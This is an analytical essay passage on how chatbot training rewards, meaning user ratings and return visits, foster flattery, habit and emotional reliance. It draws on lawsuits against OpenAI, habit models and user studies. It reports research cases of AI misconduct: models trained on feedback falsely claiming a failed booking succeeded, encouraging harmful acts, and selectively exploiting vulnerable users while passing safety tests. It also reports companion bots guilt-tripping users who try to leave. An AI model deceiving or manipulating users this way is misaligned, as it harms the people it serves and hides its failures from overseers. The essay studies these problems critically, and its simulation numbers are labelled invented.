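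OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable. It had also adjusted its methods to keep user feedback from having too much influence on training. Altman apparently believed this had dealt with the worst of the problem and that OpenAI could now have the benefits.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that, by OpenAI's count, 0.1% of users still chose it every day. That would be about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in late 2025. Many of them protested the retirement. A metric based on daily returns would count them among the product's greatest successes, but it cannot distinguish users who stayed because GPT-4o suited their work from those who could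 not bear to lose it.

### Advertising

Fortune (2025) reported that the code red also delayed OpenAI's work on advertising. The delay was brief. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of ads for adults in the United States using the free service or the cheapest subscription, which costs $8 a month. The ads would appear below answers, be clearly labelled, and not influence the answers. OpenAI has since begun the test.

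One of the principles in the announcement is "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." None of the principles covers optimising for return visits, which the August post had mentioned.

Advertising gives OpenAI a more direct incentive to increase visits from free users than from subscribers, even if no advertiser ever influences an answer. A subscriber pays the same whether she opens the app twice a month or every hour, and each extra answer costs OpenAI money. Her frequent use benefits the company mainly because people who use a service often are less likely to cancel it. A user who sees ads brings in more revenue the more often she returns with a question that OpenAI can show an ad beside.

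OpenAI's rules weaken this incentive by banning ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, and in accounts that it knows or predicts belong to minors. A user who talks to ChatGPT all night about her distress should therefore earn the company no ad revenue during that conversation. She may still earn it some the next morning, when she returns and asks for a recipe. The rules restrict where ads appear but don't limit how OpenAI chooses between model versions.

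### Claims in court

By the autumn of 2026, dozens of plaintiffs had sued OpenAI, many of them alleging that it built ChatGPT to keep people engaged. OpenAI has not conceded these allegations, and no court has yet tested them at trial.

The private lawsuits focus on GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by a litigation and advocacy group over the suicide of Alice Carrier, alleges that OpenAI designed the model to encourage engagement through sycophantic conversation. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), brought for a man who nearly died, makes a similar claim and treats OpenAI's apology for the April update as an admission. The apology supports only part of the claim, because OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become overly supportive and that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, but not that it wanted to maximise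 engagement. A company can produce a flattering chatbot without that aim if it trusts its users' ratings too much.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which was on by default, drew users "further and further into engagement". OpenAI had written after the April 2025 update that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Both claims can be true if memory most strongly affects a small number of people who confide in the chatbot for months, because their effect on an average over all users would be small.

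Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. But the states' main charge is that the company made false claims about safety, which a court could decide without examining how OpenAI chose between versions of GPT-4o. In a reply quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI cites parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. These measures don't show how it chooses which version to release. In a suit reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiff also accuses the company of putting engagement before safety.

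Selection works the same way whatever OpenAI intended, though its intent may matter a great deal to a jury. The return rates of HH and the versions it beat, how much each version flattered users, and what the people who approved the launch saw would show whether this selection happened. OpenAI has published none of these figures. Many of the private cases in California are now part of a single coordinated proceeding, where the plaintiffs' lawyers can ask for them.

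## Whether return visits reward habit more than ratings do

People come back to things partly out of habit, although OpenAI defends return visits on the grounds that people come back to ChatGPT because it is useful. When the woman with the landlord opens the app on day 30, a month of earlier visits has helped to bring her there, so a company that rewards the visit also rewards whatever habit those visits built. Her thumbs-up should reflect less of that habit, because she gives it to the one letter in front of her.

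Since before chatbots existed, economists and neuroscientists have studied how past use leads to more use, and have disagreed about whether a visit made from habit is worth anything to the visitor.

### Habit as a stock of past use

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe habit as a stock that builds up with use and wears off without it. If $c$ is how much someone consumes now and $S$ is the stock left by past consumption, then in the simplest version

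$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c - \delta S,$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. What she gets out of consuming today depends on both $c$ and $S$. Becker and Murphy call her potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later, which happens when

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}.$$

Here $\alpha_{cS}$ is how much a bigger stock adds to the benefit of consuming a little more, $-\alpha_{SS}$ reflects how quickly a growing stock makes further consumption more harmful to her future, and $\sigma$ is how heavily she discounts that future. Someone who cares little about next year has a large $\sigma$ and meets the condition more easily.

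Becker and Murphy apply this definition to work, music, jogging and religion as well as drugs, and they allow for beneficial addictions, in which past use makes a person better off later. A chatbot habit could be one of these. After a month with an assistant, the woman knows how to phrase a request and which answers to double-check, so she gets more from each visit than she did from the first. There is nothing wrong with past use bringing her back in this way.

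Becker and Murphy also argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that people foresee the consequences and choose them anyway. If so, a company could count a habitual visit like any other. The evidence for rational addiction is mixed. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* reports that earlier support for the theory was very fragile, but also that cigarette consumption fell after states passed a tax increase but before it took effect. Smokers evidently look ahead to some extent, though this doesn't show that they are content to smoke, since someone who wishes she could quit might also cut down before the price goes up.

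### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review a theory they first published in 1993. They distinguish liking, the pleasure of receiving a reward, from "wanting", the pull towards it. On their account, the brain's mesolimbic dopamine system produces "wanting" but not liking. Drugs can make this system lastingly oversensitive in some people, who then "want" the drug more without liking it more.

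The quotation marks around "wanting" distinguish it from an ordinary wish. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that this "wanting" can be unconscious and need not have a goal. Cues associated with the reward trigger it. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice and its contribution* adds that the strength of the urge depends on how closely the person associates the cue with the reward and on the state of the dopamine system at the time.

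A rating given just after an answer is probably closer to liking, and a visit prompted by a notification is closer to "wanting". In Becker and Murphy's theory, past use changes how much the next visit is worth to the user. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, the urge to return can grow even if visits are worth no more to the user than before, so a rising return rate would not show that people were enjoying the product more.

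Robinson and Berridge discuss a potential role for their theory in behavioural addictions, but they built it on drugs such as cocaine, which act on the brain directly. Applying it to an assistant that drafts letters is therefore a large extrapolation. They also treat habit theories of addiction as rivals to their own. Most people who open a chatbot with their morning coffee probably do so out of routine, which involves no craving.

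### A case for trusting visits

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study what goes wrong when a platform infers people's preferences from their behaviour. Their example is a party guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that she wants more, when she hopes he will take the bowl away. In their model, a platform can make its users worse off even if it tries only to please them and not to make a profit.

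Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, called system 1 and system 2. After each item of content, there is a probability $p$ that system 1 is hooked and takes the next item automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. There is also a probability $q$ that system 2 still wants to continue. While it does, an item is worth $\bar v$ on average. Every item, wanted or not, costs $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Expected session length $T$ and expected benefit $S$ are then

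$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In each formula, the first term comes from the part of the session the user wants, and the second comes from the part she can't make herself stop.

With the invented values $\bar v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, and no moreishness ($p = 0$), she stays for 10 items and gains 5 units of benefit. If the platform raises $p$ to 0.8, she stays for 14 items but gains only 1. If it instead finds content that genuinely interests her for longer, she also stays for 14 items but gains 7. Raising $p$ further lengthens her sessions until, above about 0.83, they become a net loss and she stops coming.

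A user can stop coming because system 2 decides whether to open the app, even though system 1 may keep her there once she does. This makes visits more trustworthy than session length. Suppose some users have better things to do, so that $W = 1.2$ for them. At $p = 0.8$, a session would leave them 1.8 units worse off, so they stay away, while users with $W = 1$ still come and stay for 14 items. The company sees longer sessions from fewer people. In Meta's terms, depth rises and breadth falls, and Kleinberg and colleagues recommend looking for this pattern as a sign of junk content.

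They also suggest asking users how satisfied they were and comparing the answers with session length. If system 1 is harder to satisfy than system 2 ($p > q$), then beyond some point longer sessions are associated with lower satisfaction. A few ratings could therefore show whether a large amount of behavioural data can be trusted.

Whether this argument supports using return visits as a reward depends on whether people return deliberately. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that moreishness is not a full model of addiction, because it leaves out how past consumption affects later use. They also note that people sometimes start using a platform without deciding to, for example when they come across its videos on another site. A notification could have much the same effect. If habit or a notification leads someone to open the app, the visit doesn't reflect a system 2 decision.

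### An invented example with two assistants

A small model shows how habit could mislead a company that compares return rates. All the numbers in it are made up. Suppose a user's chance of returning on a given day is

$$P = 0.2 + 0.4v + 0.4h,$$

where $v$ is the value of the assistant's answers, from 0 to 1, and $h$ is her habit stock, which starts at zero. The next day's stock is

$$h' = 0.8h + gP,$$

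so a fifth of the habit fades each day and use adds to it at a rate $g$.

Assistant A gives better answers ($v = 0.8$), but its users form little habit of returning ($g = 0.02$). Assistant B gives worse answers ($v = 0.6$), but its users form the habit quickly ($g = 0.15$), perhaps because it sends them a message every morning. Users who rate the answers give A higher ratings throughout.

| Day | A, returns that day | B, returns that day | A, average so far | B, average so far |
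|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 44.0% | 52.0% | 44.0% |
| 6 | 53.4% | 54.0% | 52.8% | 49.5% |
| 14 | 54.0% | 60.2% | 53.4% | 54.4% |
| 30 | 54.2% | 62.6% | 53.8% | 58.4% |

A leads by a wide margin on the first day. B overtakes it on day 6, and the rates settle at 54% for A and 63% for B. Habit accounts for 19 of B's 63 percentage points and 2 of A's 54.

A company that ran a seven-day test and compared average active days, as Meta does, would choose A, by 52.9% to 50.3%. A company that looked at day 30, as Chai did in 2023, would choose B, even though B gives worse answers.

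This is a reason to doubt the hope, shared by XiaoIce's designers and OpenAI, that measuring over a longer period corrects misleading short-term signals. Longer tests reduce the effect of novelty but not of habit, which takes time to form. If a version's lead grows over a month, the company can't tell from the return rate alone whether users are discovering how good it is or forming a habit of using it.

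B's victory also needs a large difference in habit. The long-run return rate is

$$P^* = \frac{0.2 + 0.4v}{1 - 2g},$$

so B overtakes A only if its $g$ is above about 0.094, nearly five times A's. If the two assistants formed habits equally fast, the one with better answers would win at every length of test. Two versions of an assistant that differ only in their mathematics training probably have much the same $g$, and for them return rates may be a fair guide. The risk is greater when versions differ in how warmly they talk, what they remember or how often they send notifications.

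The model also leaves out the kind of habit that Becker and Murphy consider beneficial. If B's users came back more often because they had learned to use it well, their skill should raise $v$, and they would probably rate its answers more highly too.

### Paying people to stay off social media

Economists have measured habit directly in social media use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2020 and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $50 for each hour cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150.

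The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the bonus group used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes a day less. Spending less time on the apps had made people want to spend less time on them later. If they had been using the apps only for what they offered each day, use should have gone straight back to normal when the payments ended.

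Allcott and colleagues describe this with a habit stock much like the one in the invented example:

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is use in period $t$ and $\rho$ is how much of the stock carries over. The fall from 19 minutes to 12 over three weeks implies that the effect faded by about 2% a day. In the invented example, the effect of B's habit approaches its final level by 14% a day. If chatbot habits were as slow as these, a week-long test would capture only about a seventh of the eventual effect and a month-long test about half. This is a rough figure, since it rests on two averages, but it suggests that habit could go on inflating return rates long after most A/B tests end.

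A second treatment tested whether people wanted to use the apps as much as they did. Allcott and colleagues gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, with no reward for using it. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and at the end 78% of those with the tool were still setting limits that restricted their use. People in the control group kept spending slightly more time on the apps than they had predicted, even after a reminder of their recent use.

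These results count against the idea that people manage their habits rationally. Participants who would receive the bonus in three weeks had a reason to cut down early, because a smaller habit would make the bonus easier to earn. Although they correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, they mostly ignored habit before it began. Their early response was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who take habit fully into account.

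Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the measured effect of the limits, because in their model each extra minute today also leads to more use tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand works and how habits fade. The participants were volunteers, the experiment ran early in the pandemic, and the surveys walked people through setting their limits, which most apps don't do.

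The harm was also modest. Participants in both treatments scored lower on a scale of smartphone addiction. Those who received the bonus also found it easier to concentrate, but the changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiment applies only partly to chatbots. It measured minutes of use, not whether people came back on a given day. A social media feed offers something new whenever people open it, whereas an assistant usually responds only to requests. The six apps included web browsers, which are tools much like assistants, but the headline results combine them with the other apps. Companion apps are probably closer to social media, since people open them for company and may have no task to finish.

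The same design would work well for chatbots. A company could pay some users to stay away for three weeks and then see how many came back. If habit had little to do with their earlier visits, their return rate should recover almost at once.

### What ratings get wrong

The argument so far makes ratings look better than they are. Ratings are scarce, and users give them before they know how the response worked out. Training on ratings may also teach a model to please users in ways that harm them.

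In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used a method called KTO, which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The simulated users were language models that the researchers had told what kind of person to imitate.

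In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. It learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

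The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users easy to exploit and had the rest reward good advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while treating everyone else well. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change.

The remedies worked poorly. When safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little, even though scores on the safety tests improved. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, this filtering mostly replaced lying with talking people out of the trip, which is harder to spot.

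The study is dated as evidence about today's assistants. Its largest model had 27 billion parameters, and its simulated users were designed to be exploitable. Later work with real people has found the same tendency in milder forms. When Han and colleagues trained a reward model on hearts from Meta AI users, it sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that thumbs ratings could help make a deployed assistant flatter users.

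None of this makes return visits the safer reward. Williams and colleagues point out that a model can exploit a user's weaknesses more easily than a paid annotator's, because it usually knows nothing about the annotator. A reward for return visits also comes from the person the model is talking to, so it carries the same risk. The risk might be greater, since the model could gain from influencing the user over many conversations. The researchers saw no significant increase in harm when they trained over up to 10 steps of a conversation instead of one or two, but the training was too unstable for the result to be conclusive.

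### Flattery raises both signals

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked the same people to rate a chatbot's answers and say whether they would use it again. Their experiments are therefore the most direct comparison of the two signals, at least for flattery.

They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases where the forum's readers had not.

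They then ran three experiments. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher people rated the flattering version on scales from one to seven, with approximate 95% margins of error.

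| Experiment | Quality of the answers | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute (804 people) | +0.64 (± 0.34) | +0.83 (± 0.41) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +0.90 (± 0.35) | +0.96 (± 0.42) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +0.46 (± 0.20) | +0.61 (± 0.28) |

Flattery raised both the rating and the wish to return every time. It raised the wish to return slightly more, but the margins of error overlap heavily and people may use the two scales differently. There is no sign here that the wish to return is less affected by flattery.

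After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, 50% of those who had received a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 75% of those who had not.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers instructed the critical chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have preferred the flattering chatbot because it didn't scold them. A tactful chatbot that occasionally disagreed might have scored nearly as well.

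Participants also answered both questions within minutes of a single conversation. They had not yet formed a habit, so in the invented example's terms $h$ was still zero. The experiments therefore show that flattery can make answers seem more valuable than they are, and that this affects the wish to return as much as the rating. They can't show what habit would have added over the following month.

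### Where the signals diverge

Return visits would work better than ratings for the booking chatbot. The user gives a thumbs-up because she thinks she has a ticket. A week later she is at the airport without one, and she probably won't use that assistant again. The delay helps because by then the failure is obvious and she knows what caused it.

Return visits seldom reveal flattery. Someone whose chatbot assures him that he was right in a quarrel may never apologise to his friend. If the friendship ends, he can blame the friend and may go back to the chatbot for sympathy. Measuring return visits after a month helps only if the user has found out that the advice was bad and connects the result with the chatbot. This often happens with letters, code and bookings, but often doesn't with advice about relationships.

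Habit produces the opposite pattern. It should distort ratings less than return visits, because a user can think an answer mediocre and still open the app the next morning. This is true only if the company looks at the share of ratings that are positive rather than their number. Suppose that in the invented example users approve of 80% of A's answers and 75% of B's, and rate one answer per visit. Once the return rates have settled, A collects 43 thumbs-ups a day per 100 users and B collects 47. A company that counts thumbs-ups would choose B even though people like its answers less. Habit also affects whose ratings the company sees, since people who have left give none.

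In ordinary use, ratings and return visits mostly agree, since people who dislike the answers are more likely to leave. Among new Meta AI users, Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in the thumbs-down ratio went with 7% lower odds of being active in the second week, after controlling for first-day use. But two weeks is early for a habit to have formed, and neither this correlation nor Chai's experiments can show which signal would make the better reward.

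A company could separate value from habit by swapping users between versions. In the invented example, if A's and B's users swapped after day 30, the return rate of B's former users would jump from 63% to 71%, because they would have better answers as well as their old habit, and then sink slowly towards 54%. The return rate of A's former users would drop from 54% to 46% and then climb slowly towards 63%. The sudden 8-point changes measure the difference in value, and the slow drift afterwards measures the difference in habit.

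In principle, then, return visits reward habit more than ratings do, and the social media experiment makes a substantial effect plausible. The size of the effect for chatbots depends mainly on how much versions of a chatbot differ in the habits they form in users. That difference is likely to be small for an assistant that people use for code and letters, and larger for one they turn to for company. For the latter, trials of chatbot relationships are more relevant evidence than research on social media.

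## Emotional reliance and its effect on session length and returns

Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that stopping is distressing or the chatbot displaces other support. Someone who opens a chatbot for company may return because talking to it helps, or because they have come to need it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that attachment is a predictable result of optimising chatbots for warmth and continued use.

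The argument is that people talk longer or come back when a chatbot is warm, talks about its feelings or resists goodbyes, so rewarding engagement in training strengthens these behaviors and some users come to rely on the chatbot. Experiments show that resisting a goodbye lengthens a conversation and that warmth increases attachment, but the evidence that engagement rewards strengthen either behavior is mostly indirect.

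### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of logs, and in more than half of the very long ones.

They then checked how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness, never did this.

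The researchers tested these replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, with a slightly less warm version of the plain goodbye, and rated their intention to stop using such an app from 0 to 100. The table gives averages.

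| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds before leaving | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs her | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

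Every attempt to keep people from leaving worked, but enjoyment wasn't the reason they stayed. People stayed out of curiosity when the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, and anger helped to explain the extra messages in all five groups. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. In three quarters of 250 conversations in which people had written again, they repeated that they were leaving, which a company that counts messages would record as engagement.

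The effect doesn't require emotional reliance. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, with a chatbot the participants had only just started using. On average, it kept them chatting for less than an extra minute and a half. They had said goodbye because they were instructed to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who wants to go to bed. They also rated their feelings only after the chat, when they may have misremembered why they stayed.

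Session length and return visits would probably reward different replies. Rewarding session length favours all five attempts to keep the user from leaving. If people act on their stated intentions, rewarding return visits would penalise grabbing the user's arm or pleading, but not teasing the user with a secret, which was the most effective way to keep people talking.

### How a reward would score a goodbye

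Chai's continuation rule from 2023 shows how an engagement reward could teach a chatbot to discourage users from leaving. With $K=2$, an answer counts as engaging if at least two user messages follow it, so a polite goodbye counts as a failure if the user then leaves. The "one more thing" reply drew 3.6 further messages on average, so it would often count as a success. A reward model trained on enough such labels should learn to score it higher, and best-of-N selection would then show it to users whenever the chat model generated it as a candidate. Chai's no-retry rule would count either reply as acceptable unless the user regenerated it. Meta's reward for hearts, by contrast, led its general assistant to say "bye" more often.

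It is harder to show that engagement rewards caused the replies in the audit. Chai has the best-documented continuation reward, but of the five apps whose characters clung to users, its characters did so the least. Its other training may have counteracted the reward, or its chat model may seldom have written clinging replies for the reward model to choose. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning. A chatbot could also learn it from fiction, where people often beg each other to stay.

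There is some experimental evidence that rewards based on user behaviour change a chatbot's manner. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues trained bots on signals such as users' sentiment and conversation length, and the bots became more cheerful and supportive. But nobody measured whether the testers became attached to them.

### Declarations of love in long conversations

Chatbots other than companion apps also profess feelings. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose logs contained signs of delusion. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand.

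After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, exaggerated its abilities or told the user that their ideas had grand significance.

It is tempting to conclude that declarations of love keep people talking, but the analysis can't separate this from the reverse. Moore and colleagues predicted how many messages remained, while controlling for the message's relative position in the conversation. If a conversation has $N$ messages in all and a fraction $p$ of them has gone by, the number remaining is

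$$R = (1-p)N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log R = \log(1-p) + \log N.$$

With $p$ held constant, only $N$, the length of the whole conversation, varies. The result therefore mainly shows that long conversations contain more romance than short ones, which would be true even if people simply took a few hundred messages to become romantic. Moore and colleagues accept that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

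The chatbots also followed the users' lead. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Responding this way could still draw a vulnerable person further in, but it is different from starting the romance to keep her in the conversation.

The logs come from only 19 people, many of them from a support group, so they can't be used to estimate how common any of this is. They also include no comparison group of people who flirted with a chatbot for months without harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chats, describes a milder sequence in which users told the chatbot their troubles, received support and then expressed dependence on it. One wrote that venting to an AI made them sad because "it feels like I have no one else".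 That person may have lacked company before they started using the chatbot.

### Liking it less and missing it more

Only a randomised trial can separate the effect of a warm chatbot from the circumstances of the people who seek one out. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran one with 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a steering vector, a pattern added to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make it more relationship-seeking. With the vector added, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and past experiences, shared things about itself and expressed more interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made the model cold and formal. They set the strength with a multiplier $\lambda$, from −1 to 1.

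Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned people at random to discuss either emotional topics or British politics.

After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment grew over the month. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Over the whole month, it was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions.

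Kirk and colleagues interpret this as Robinson and Berridge's "wanting" without liking, but the resemblance is only partial. Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad about an ending without craving more. Since everyone followed the same timetable, the trial can't show whether warmth lengthens sessions or brings people back. The nearest measure was how much participants intended to seek AI companionship in future, which was 5.8 points higher after a month with a relationship-seeking version. A single session had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

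Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends. Liking fell while separation distress rose for 23% of them, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because liking fell for 41% of participants and distress rose for 68%, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated.

The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. Combining a relationship-seeking version with emotional topics, as companion apps do, produced one more case for every 11 people.

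Engagement ratings, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, at a vector strength of around $\lambda = 0.5$, and fell when the chatbot became effusive. Training a model to maximise engagement might therefore not produce the most extreme behaviour, but it would bring the model close to the level of warmth that creates the most attachment. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about $\lambda = 0.28$.

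Training a chatbot on users' ratings of how engaging it is would push it in the same direction, especially if a company collected the ratings after a first conversation. Training on ratings of helpfulness would not, because people found the relationship-seeking and cold versions equally helpful throughout the month. At least for warmth, what a company asks users to rate may matter as much as whether it trains on ratings or behaviour.

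Greater attachment brought no measurable benefit or harm. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, both well within the margin of error. People who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that daily emotional chats may displace something better rather than do direct damage, but a month of ten-minute sessions is a short time to test either possibility.

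### Heavy use and loneliness

Outside trials, people choose how much to use a chatbot, and most make little emotional use of it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. On most measures, the majority of these users showed signs of emotional use in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few showed them in more than half. Over three months, emotional use mostly stayed level or declined, but it grew for a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something in these people's lives caused the increase.

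The two organisations also ran a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the trial, using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. ChatGPT replied in text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and participants talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

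Most participants chatted for little more than the required minimum. The tenth who spent the most time chatting ended the month more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and socialising less with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so the trial doesn't show that the extra time caused the dependence.

Selection alone could produce such a link. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of users are lonely, and that 30% of them become heavy users, compared with 5% of everyone else. Heavy users then make up 10% of the total, and 60% of them are lonely, even if chatting has no effect on loneliness. The trial does contain signs of selection, since participants who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT.

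In the randomised comparisons, Fang and colleagues first reported that people using either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people using text, after controlling for time spent. This is the wrong comparison for judging engagement, because if an engaging voice makes people more dependent by getting them to talk for longer, comparing only people who talked for equally long hides the effect. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned voices or topics.

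The one hint that the engaging voice increased use is that the most common assignment among the heaviest tenth of users was an engaging voice with a free choice of topic. This evidence is thin because that tenth was fewer than 100 people, spread over nine groups. The trial was also much less able than Kirk and colleagues' to detect small effects. Because everyone used a chatbot, it can't show whether people would have been better off without one, although participants as a whole finished slightly less lonely and socialising a little less.

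*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longer study, surveyed 1,182 people who already used Character.AI, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Continued use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. The year-long gap makes this finding more relevant to lasting reliance than a four-week trial. But the cause could be something else, such as a marriage breaking up, which may lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. A quarter of those who answered the second time had stopped using chatbots altogether, so evidently not everyone stays attached. The researchers corrected statistically for people who dropped out, but no correction can show how those people were actually doing.

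### Relief that wears off overnight

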